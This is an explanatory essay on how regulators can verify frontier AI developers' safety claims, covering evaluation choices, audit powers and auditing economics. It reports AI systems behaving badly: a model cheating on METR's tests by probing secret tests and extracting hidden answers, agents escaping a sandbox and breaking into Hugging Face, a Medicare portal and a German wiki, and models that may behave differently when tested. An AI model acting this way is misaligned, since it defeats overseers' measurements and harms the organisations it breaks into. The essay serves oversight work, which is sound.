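# How regulators can verify AI developers' safety claims, and what discretionary audit powers add

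## Safety claims, and the powers regulators have to check them

Verifying AI safety claims means that regulators or outside auditors check what companies say about the dangers of their own AI systems. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. These companies run most of the safety tests on their own models. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest of them to document how they assess certain catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A regulator that reads those documents still knows far less about the systems than the company that wrote them, a gap economists call information asymmetry.

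A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system lacks a dangerous capability, that a safeguard works, or that the company followed a promised procedure. Suppose a fictional developer, Larkmoor, wants to release a new model. It sends its regulator a letter stating that the model falls below the danger threshold for biological weapons, meaning that it could not substantially help an untrained person make one. Larkmoor attaches a test report in which the model answered 31 of 100 expert-written questions correctly. Larkmoor's own policy sets the threshold at 50. The letter and the report are Larkmoor's submitted evidence.

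The regulator can at least hold Larkmoor to the statement. In California, a large developer that misstates its catastrophic risks or breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. But the penalty for a false statement deters little if nobody can find out that the statement was false.

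Verification means checking whether a claim is true by means that do not depend only on the word of the party making it. Larkmoor's test was an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A regulator that reads the report learns the result but has not verified it. Some statements cannot be checked at all. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear, and acknowledges that some important claims fall outside this definition. "Our model is safe" hardly meets it. A developer could instead claim that its model scores below 50 on a particular set of questions, which is verifiable but covers much less than the regulator wants to know.

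### Four kinds of claim

Capability claims concern what a model can do. One good demonstration, which anyone with access can repeat, shows that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one requires an argument that nobody could have drawn it out with better prompts, more time or extra tools. The claim in Larkmoor's letter is that a capability is absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can establish that a capability is present but not that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They restrict this argument to high-consequence claims and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for verifying narrow limits on capability.

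Safeguard claims concern the barriers around a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Once the product is on the market, outsiders can attack the filter without the company's help, so a false claim is fairly easy to expose. Failed attacks still leave the claim uncertain, since the attackers may just have run out of ideas.

Security claims concern how well a developer protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft or tampering. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document setting out one way to comply with the AI Act, commit to guard against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. Kodama and Chen point out that the insiders include the model itself, which might copy out its own weights. Customers cannot check any of this by using the product. The methods for checking it are familiar from other industries,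 and most of the difficulty is in gaining access to the developer.

Procedure claims are about what the company did, such as running the tests before release or having a named officer sign off. They are easy to check where records exist. For example, the Code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release, and a regulator with the access records could check in an afternoon whether they had that long. But procedure claims are also the least informative about danger, since a company can follow a poor procedure exactly.

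### What the firm knows and what the firm did

The formal theory of auditing makes a basic distinction between hidden information and hidden action, which applies across these kinds of claim. Hidden information is something the firm knows and the regulator does not. For example, Larkmoor might have left a second test run, in which the model scored 58, out of its report. Hidden action is something the firm did, or failed to do, without the regulator seeing it. For example, Larkmoor might have promised to spend two weeks trying to draw out the model's best performance and spent only two days.

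An auditor who suspects a missing test run can look for it in the logs or, failing that, test the model again. The two days of half-hearted effort leave only records, and if nobody kept them, testing the model again won't show how little effort Larkmoor made. The prospect of an audit may persuade Larkmoor to put in the full two weeks. It can also affect whether Larkmoor reports what the model is able to do, but it can't change the model's abilities.

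Regulators know least about models that companies use only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they have no independent way to learn what internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The paper also points out that regulators need facts such as the computing power used in training to show that a system falls under their rules, but often lack authority to demand those facts until they have shown that the rules apply. California partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to write regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

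### A ladder of verification

A regulator that has received Larkmoor's letter can respond in roughly five ways. Each requires more of the regulator than the one before and relies less on Larkmoor's word.

A regulator can read the submission. A careful reader may notice that the report mentions 100 questions while its appendix lists 80, or that the threshold of 50 is unexplained. This takes one expert a few days.

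The regulator can ask Larkmoor which version of the model took the test and how many attempts it got at each question. Larkmoor answers that the model had one attempt, though a determined user would make many more. The answers are still Larkmoor's own, but they commit the company to specific claims that someone could later prove false.

A regulator can reproduce a result from the developer's logs. Officials obtain the transcripts, score them again, and find that the marking software rejected nine correct answers because of their formatting, so the true score was 40. Rescoring works well for honest mistakes, but it catches dishonesty only if the logs are genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's internal workings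 was decisive for catching the swaps, and extra queries or computing power could not fully make up for its absence. The models in that experiment were small classifiers, so the finding is suggestive at best for a system like Larkmoor's.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a technical remedy in which the test code, the test data and the model's weights all go into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. The hardware then issues a cryptographic proof tying the published score to those inputs, and the developer never has to show anyone the weights. The proof can confirm that the model got that score on that test, but not that the test was any good.

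The regulator can run an independent test. Its own specialists write new questions, allow ten attempts at each, give the model a search tool, and get a score of 58. Nobody at Larkmoor lied, but the company did not test the model hard enough. Testing at this level takes skilled staff, computing power and early access to the model. Even with all three, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

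Finally, the regulator can inspect the organisation by interviewing staff, reading internal records and examining security. Inspectors at Larkmoor learn that its engineers have been using a stronger, untested version of the model for months. They could not have discovered this by examining only the model in the letter.

Actual inspections of AI companies have been much more limited. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

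In an audit, someone outside the team responsible for a developer's claims or practices examines them using information that is not public. A university group that tests a released chatbot through its ordinary interface is doing an evaluation, not an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust, with the top level strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the upper two not yet feasible. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that any paying user has.

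### Who may look, and when

Regulators need permission to make more demanding checks, and in the United States that permission has come mostly from the companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that by June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, had voluntary agreements with five developers for pre-release access. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September, which provides for internal and external auditors, is also voluntary. Several bills in Congress would go further, some with support from both parties, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final law would contain.

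Where the law does grant regulators power to audit, the audits are either discretionary or mandatory. A discretionary audit power lets the regulator audit when it chooses but does not oblige it to. A mandatory audit is one the law requires at set times or when certain events occur, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Larkmoor knows roughly when to expect an audit under an annual mandate, but under a discretionary power it cannot know whether the regulator will ever come.

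The legislature must separately decide whether officials or private auditors do the work. Either can carry out discretionary or mandatory audits, and all four combinations exist. The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself, through its AI Office, or appoint independent experts to do so (summarised in the European Commission's *Article 92*). Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028, which Tam, in *United States*, counts among the more concrete duties that states have created. Mandatory audits by officials are found only outside AI. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes, describes the cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, in which public bodies judge the evidence.

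| | Officials do the work | Private auditors do the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Discretionary** | AI Office evaluations of general-purpose models | Experts whom the European Commission appoints |
| **Mandatory** | Cybersecurity audits of US nuclear plants | Annual audits of large AI developers in Illinois, from 2028 |

Stein and colleagues distinguish private auditors appointed by a public body from those selected by the company, and they expect company-selected auditors to be more lenient because they hope to be hired again. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same concern about letting developers pick their safety auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk stands to lose money by misjudging it.

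Supporters of outside checks also disagree about how much of the work governments should do. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and private firms to handle governance and security audits under public oversight. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues prefer private auditors for nearly everything, with governments setting standards and punishing negligent audits. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep the necessary experts, and do not want power over AI oversight concentrated in one institution.

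### Two positions on developers' evidence

Some argue that regulators should rely mainly on what developers submit. Developers built the systems, employ many of the people who understand them and hold the data. Regulators are short of staff. In what they describe as a very rough estimate, Stein and colleagues say a public auditing body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees. Each outsider with deep access also adds a way for trade secrets or personal data to leak.

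EU legislators accepted a version of this reasoning for a different class of product, the "high-risk" systems used in fields such as recruitment and education. The European Commission's *Recital 125* cites professional certifiers' limited experience as a reason for leaving most assessments to the provider, at least at first. Self-reporting can also include safeguards against lying. California combines it with fines and legal protection for employees who reveal violations, so a company that lies risks exposure by its own staff.

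The opposing view is that unverified evidence from an interested party is not enough. Developers test their own models while racing to release them, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders who see only the published results cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld bad ones. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Seth and Sankarapu make a similar complaint about California law. On their reading, the state kept the catastrophic-risk claims of an earlier, vetoed bill but dropped the third-party determination that would have tested them.

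Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* draws a comparison with medicine, where companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is a good one, though it partly supports both sides, since drug companies run their own trials but aren't free to decide how.

There is some direct evidence that outside testing finds safety problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes that identified safety issues, which the developers then fixed. These tests are also weak evidence against the claim that governments lack the necessary skill, although they were few and the companies had agreed to them.

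The AI industry's position on compulsory outside evaluation is mixed. Companies fought it in Europe, and it was dropped from the California and New York bills before they became law. But in September 2026 a senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Developers' expertise is a strong reason to let them produce the evidence, but a weaker reason to leave it unchecked, because rescoring Larkmoor's transcripts takes far less skill than designing the test did. The argument that regulators lack the staff to check claims is strongest when a developer says that a dangerous capability or behavior is absent, because the regulator's testers then have to be about as good as Larkmoor's own.

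## How a developer's evaluation becomes evidence for a regulator

Larkmoor's staff produced the test report attached to its letter in seven steps. They chose the tasks, chose a version of the model, tried to draw out its best performance, marked the answers, compared the total with a threshold, wrote the report, and removed whatever was too sensitive to share. At each step, an honest and reasonable choice could have made the model look safer than it was.

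### Tasks, versions and effort

Larkmoor wants to know whether its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It can't test this directly, so it asks the model 100 written questions instead. Questions about facts are the easiest to write and mark. But a model can do badly on obscure facts and still be good at explaining why an experiment failed, which may be the help a novice needs most.

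Readers of model reports often can't tell what a test measured. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not see whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

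The answer format can also affect whether an evaluation detects a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting laboratory work, by asking it to pick the single correct answer from a list. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have failed to detect the improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

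Next, Larkmoor has to choose which version of the model to test. Its testers take the version available in the week they are free, and the engineers then keep training the model for another month. The testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score close to zero, and the regulator will learn that it refuses but almost nothing about what it knows. That knowledge matters if someone defeats the safeguards or steals the weights. Kodama and Chen explain that the EU Code therefore lists access to minimally guardrailed versions as something evaluators may need.

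Testing without safeguards can be hazardous, though. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during cybersecurity evaluations of models running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the main cause was a highly capable research model that it used only internally. A cautious company could have good reasons to test a more restricted version, and it would then report a lower score.

The third step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Suppose Larkmoor's model always answers 38 of the 100 questions correctly, never answers 42 correctly, and has a 10% chance of getting each of the other 20 right on any attempt. With one attempt at each question, it averages 40 correct answers. With ten attempts, it has a 65% chance of getting each of those 20 questions right at least once, so its average rises to 51, above Larkmoor's threshold of 50.

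Larkmoor could defend allowing the model only one attempt, since an untrained person might not recognise the right answer among ten, though that defence is weaker if the person can try each answer out. A regulator can weigh these arguments only if it knows how many attempts the model had and what tools it could use. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of elicitation.

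### Marking the answers

Larkmoor's marking software rejected nine of the model's 40 correct answers because of their formatting, so the report gave the score as 31. Software errors can also raise a score, but staff are more likely to look for errors when a score is alarming than when it is reassuring. The errors that remain will therefore tend to make the model look safer than it is.

Scoring a test is much harder when the model breaks the rules. In June 2026 METR, an independent research organisation that tests frontier models, published the results of its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes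 to a whole day.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

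There are three simple ways to score a run in which the model cheats. Counting it as a failure assumes the model can't do the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it can. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions but throws away data. Suppose a model makes twenty attempts at day-long tasks, solving six honestly, cheating on six and failing eight. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 43% if they are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. The testers would say that the model can usually do a day's work only if they counted the cheating runs as successes.

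METR worked out Sol's time horizon in all three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None stated; METR considers its tasks unreliable at this length |

Transformer places a model with an 11.3-hour horizon roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so a regulator that saw only the first figure would have thought Sol about that capable. It would not have known that a different scoring rule raised the estimate more than twentyfold, or that the model had cheated. The cheating is important safety information in itself, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules too.

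The other figures would also have misled a regulator that saw only one of them. The 270-hour figure, nearly seven working weeks, suggests a leap in ability that METR did not believe had happened. The 71-hour figure has an interval that extends to more than five years of full-time work, so it is a less sensible compromise than it looks. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

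METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. So even an independent tester with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails relied partly on the developer's evidence for its main conclusion.

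OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication. The two had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

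### Thresholds, reports and redactions

Larkmoor compares its 31 with a threshold of 50, which means little unless the regulator knows why the company chose 50. Human performance is one natural reference point. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one of the six tests than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard for such tests, warns about claims that a model scored above the human average without defining how expert the humans were.

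Even a well-founded threshold can become outdated if the test changes. OpenAI cautions that readers should generally not compare results in its latest GPT-5.6 documentation directly with scores in older system cards (its safety reports), because its graders, datasets and policies change over time. A regulator that wants to know whether risk is rising therefore needs the company to rerun the old model on the new test.

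Companies also rarely say in advance what result would change their minds. None of the three reports from spring 2025 gave concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions about capability. Without such conditions, if the threshold for concern is 50, a company whose model scores 51 can decide, perhaps correctly, that the test was too crude and look at other evidence. It would have no reason to look further if the model scored 49.

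Writing the report can introduce further errors. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how Anthropic's models were being used internally. METR (2026) reviewed this argument with access to non-public material and found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

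The safety claim was probably true, but the submitted evidence did not support it, and a regulator reading the summary could not have spotted the miscounted response. Not every review finds such problems. METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and judged that the company had generally represented the evidence clearly.

Finally, Larkmoor removes the sample questions from its report because they could help someone trying to make a weapon. Readers can then no longer see that most of the questions test recall. One remedy is to have an outsider read both the full and redacted versions. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. This can work well, but only if the company agrees to show someone the full text.

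### How complete the reports are

Reed and colleagues scored the three model reports against STREAM, which asks for details such as the exact version of the model and the number of test runs. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. No single test was documented that completely. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

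The sample was only three reports, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored worse. The reports came out before the standard did, so the companies could not have written them to meet it. All three researchers helped write the standard, although they gave the companies a chance to dispute the scores.

A more complete report doesn't necessarily describe a better test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI evaluations, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of quality when it measures only documentation. Larkmoor could state its question count, model version and number of attempts and score well for completeness, even though one attempt was too few. The regulator could at least see the problem from the report.

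### Incidents that outsiders learned of late

Evaluations and training runs also produce logs, which may record things the company did not intend to test. On 19 June 2026 (Australian time), an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

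Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

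Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited to contact those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned it was better to give partial information early (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) adds that Kwon described new measures to prevent a repeat.

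OpenAI's explanation is believable, and the company did come forward. The Australian government was also slow. The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. But while OpenAI was gathering facts, only OpenAI knew about the hole in the portal, so the agency could not close it.

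A second case became public in early September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after that story appeared, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company acknowledged that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training and testing. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but Fortune (2026) reports that it would not say when. The AI Act sets a deadline of 15 days for reporting serious incidents and two days for the most severe, and without the date of the report, the public can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

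### Promises kept and promises changed

Developers also make promises about how they will test, and two studies have tried to check whether they keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the commitments they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 60%. The researchers could use only public information, so a company that did the work without disclosing it would score badly. They blame this partly on the design of the scheme, which included no way to monitor what companies did.

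*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines the safety frameworks in which developers set danger thresholds and say what they will do when a model crosses one. Zhu collected the public versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each substantive change, he checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed it.

Under a strict test, 64% of the changes were silent, meaning that the company's account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient test, which accepts a vague mention, 30% were silent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict test, companies were silent about 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

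Some of this has an innocent explanation, because people who write changelogs list the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. Zhu points out that this would explain patchy disclosure but not why weakened commitments go unmentioned more often. His figures should be read with some caution. He counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which inflates the three-quarters figure. An AI model did the first round of coding, models also ran the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

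Zhu also found that, since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of the text. A regulator can use it to find every change, though it doesn't indicate which changes matter.

### The case for relying on developers

Developers' expertise is the most obvious reason to rely on them. They know how to get the best out of their own models, and outsiders need their help even to set up a test. OpenAI gave METR a guide to the software that runs its coding agents, for example. The Sol evaluation also suggests that outside expertise doesn't solve the hardest measurement problems. But many of the weaknesses described above were not hard to find. Noticing a missing survey response takes no special knowledge of Claude, and the better format for the virology test came from the outside organisation that wrote the test.

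The argument from computing power is stronger. OpenAI says its models are reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No regulator could easily match that, and Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So regulators will probably have to rely on developers to search their own logs. But that doesn't require letting developers decide when to share what they find, since a shortage of computing power didn't cause the month's delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

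Speed matters because new models come out every few months, and a slow check can be out of date by the time it arrives. The record is mixed. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done in Australia, and the Australian government then took days to pass on an email. Outside researchers can be quick when they have access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its 37-page account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, and that METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day, even with the limited access described in the previous section.

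Developers also have good reason not to publish some information, such as test questions that could help a terrorist, but this is a much weaker reason not to show it to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. The METR reviews show that AI companies can do the same. Companies can share information confidentially without gaining influence over what outsiders publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI that developers use internally, the participating companies had no right to approve the publication, though METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

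Legal liability is the remaining safeguard. Large penalties may well deter outright lies, but they don't let a regulator take a company's statements at face value, because most of the gaps described here involved no false statement. OpenAI accurately reported the format of its virology test, and a company that submitted the figure of 11.3 hours would have been reporting METR's standard result. Larkmoor's report truthfully gives the score that its software produced.

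A developer is liable for not reporting an incident only if it has a duty to report. Australia was still considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cybersecurity incidents when Kwon testified, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, counted from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that finds one by reading its logs two months late can still report on time. California also fines developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but a developer can avoid these fines by weakening its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu notes that it doesn't have to list what it changed.

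## The economics of auditing a firm that knows more than its regulator

Regulators of water, electricity and telephone companies had to set prices that covered the companies' costs, which usually only the companies knew. In the 1980s economists used mathematical models to work out when a regulator in this position should pay for an audit and what it should do with the result. Much, but not all, of their reasoning carries over to AI developers.

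### Paying for an honest report

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied how to regulate a monopolist when only the monopolist knows its costs. The regulator first announces the price and subsidy for each cost the firm might report, and the firm then reports its cost. Baron and Myerson looked for the schedule of prices and subsidies that does the most for society while ensuring that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by lying.

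Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, simplify the problem to two possible costs. Suppose a water company can supply a unit for either $4 or $6, and the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. Customers would buy 40 million units at a price of $6. If the regulator sets the price at whatever cost the company reports, a $4 company will report $6 and make $2 on each unit, or $80 million in total. To get an honest report, the regulator must let the $4 company earn that $80 million anyway. Economists call this an information rent, the profit a firm makes from knowing something the regulator doesn't.

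The regulator can shrink the rent by making the high-cost report less attractive. Suppose it sets a price of $7 for a company that reports costs of $6, and takes back the extra dollar per unit through a fixed charge of $30 million. A company whose costs are $6 still breaks even. A company with costs of $4 that reports $6 now makes $2 on only 30 million units, so the regulator needs to leave it only $60 million in profit to get an honest report. But when costs really are $6, customers buy 10 million fewer units than they would at a price of $6, a loss of about $5 million.

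Armstrong and Sappington give a formula for the best price to set after a high-cost report:

price = c_H + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × (c_H − c_L)

Here c_H and c_L are the high and low costs, φ is the probability that costs are low, and α is the value the regulator puts on a dollar of company profit compared with a dollar for customers. If α is one half, the formula gives a price of $7 for the water company. If the regulator valued both dollars equally (α = 1), it would leave the price at $6 and accept the larger rent.

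### Adding an audit

In Baron and Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), the regulator can pay to observe the firm's actual costs after setting the price. The best policy is to audit when the firm has reported high costs and to order a refund to customers if the actual costs are lower than the report implied. The regulator has no reason to audit a low-cost report, because a firm that reports low costs gets a low price and so gains nothing by reporting them falsely.

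Baron and Besanko assume that an audit finds the true cost. Armstrong and Sappington show that even an unreliable audit can get a company to report its cost truthfully, if the law allows large enough rewards and penalties. Suppose an audit of the water company points to low costs 80% of the time when costs are low, and 20% of the time when they are high. The regulator sets the price at $6 for a company that reports a cost of $6, pays it $30 million if the audit supports the report, and fines it $120 million if the audit contradicts it. An honest company breaks even on average, because an 80% chance of $30 million offsets a 20% chance of losing $120 million. A lying company expects to lose $90 million from the audit, which is more than the $80 million it makes from the lie. The regulator therefore gets a truthful report without paying any rent or raising the price.

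This works only if the company doesn't mind risk, since an honest one still pays $120 million one time in five. It also requires a large fine. If the law capped the fine at $40 million, and the regulator cut the reward to $10 million to match, a lying company would expect to lose only $30 million on the audit and would come out $50 million ahead overall. The regulator would then have to go back to paying rents and distorting prices.

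Audits also cost money. If fines had no limit, a regulator could audit very rarely and punish very severely. Armstrong and Sappington explain that when fines are limited, the regulator audits reports of high costs with a fixed probability that balances the expense of auditing against the value of the information.

### Which claims to audit in AI

A water company benefits from reporting high costs, while an AI developer benefits from reporting low risk. Larkmoor can release its model without further delay if the regulator accepts its letter, but it would have faced months of work on safeguards if the letter had put the model above the danger threshold. The regulator should therefore audit claims that risk is low.

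The rule needs a qualification, because developers also want to impress customers and investors. Armstrong and Sappington describe a firm whose fixed costs are high when its cost per unit is low. If it exaggerates its cost per unit, it implicitly understates its fixed costs, and when the two effects are about the same size, the regulator learns the truth without having to pay the firm to reveal it. Larkmoor faces a milder version of this conflict if its salespeople describe the model as an outstanding research biologist. A regulator can easily compare the sales material with the letter.

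Baron and Besanko also found that the regulator's decision to audit depends on the price it allowed the firm to charge. For AI, this suggests basing the decision on what the developer may do if its claim is accepted. A claim that clears a model for public release deserves more checking than one that clears it for a small trial.

### Where the comparison fails

An auditor can calculate the water company's costs by adding up invoices, but can't establish in the same way that Larkmoor's model lacks a capability. The chance that an audit of the model detects a false claim is therefore below 100%, and the regulator may not know how far below.

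Larkmoor may not know the truth either. The monopolist in Baron and Myerson's model knows its costs, but Larkmoor gave its AI model one attempt at each question and may sincerely believe the result. A fine for lying can't deter an honest mistake, though a fine for careless testing might persuade Larkmoor to test more thoroughly. Armstrong and Sappington cover a related case in which the regulator can see a firm's costs but not how hard it tried to reduce them. High costs may then be due to bad luck or little effort, much as a low test score may be due to a weak model or careless testing.

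The refund is a bigger problem, because a water company can pay back customers it has overcharged, but no payment will undo the harm if Larkmoor's model helps someone make a weapon. Baron and Besanko's regulator can wait until the year's accounts are in, but an audit of Larkmoor that comes too late is nearly useless. *Timely inspection and deterrence* covers agreements with a "critical time", the longest period within which inspectors must detect a violation to meet the agreement's objectives. For Larkmoor, that period might end when it releases the model, and would certainly end if it published the weights, since nobody can recall them.

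Armstrong and Sappington mention a way to avoid the information problem altogether when the regulator doesn't care how money is divided between the firm and its customers. The regulator promises to pay the firm an amount equal to the whole benefit its customers receive, and the firm then maximizes its profit by choosing the price that is best for society. The equivalent for AI would be to make developers pay for all the harm they cause. This might work well for ordinary accidents, but a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

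Unlike Baron and Myerson's regulator, AI regulators also don't normally pay developers for unwelcome news. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) removed these payments from the model and found that, under certain conditions, the best remaining policy is a price cap, which sets the same ceiling whatever the firm's costs are. Sometimes the best cap is so low that firms with the highest costs can't operate. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety requirement that applies to every large developer regardless of what it reports about its model. Such a rule would burden some harmless models, but developers couldn't escape it by reporting a low risk.

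### How often to audit

Suppose Larkmoor would gain G dollars from a false claim, perhaps by releasing its model several months early. The regulator audits any given claim with probability p. An audit of a false claim detects the falsehood with probability d, and Larkmoor then pays a fine of F. On average the lie costs Larkmoor p × d × F, so lying doesn't pay when

p × d × F ≥ G

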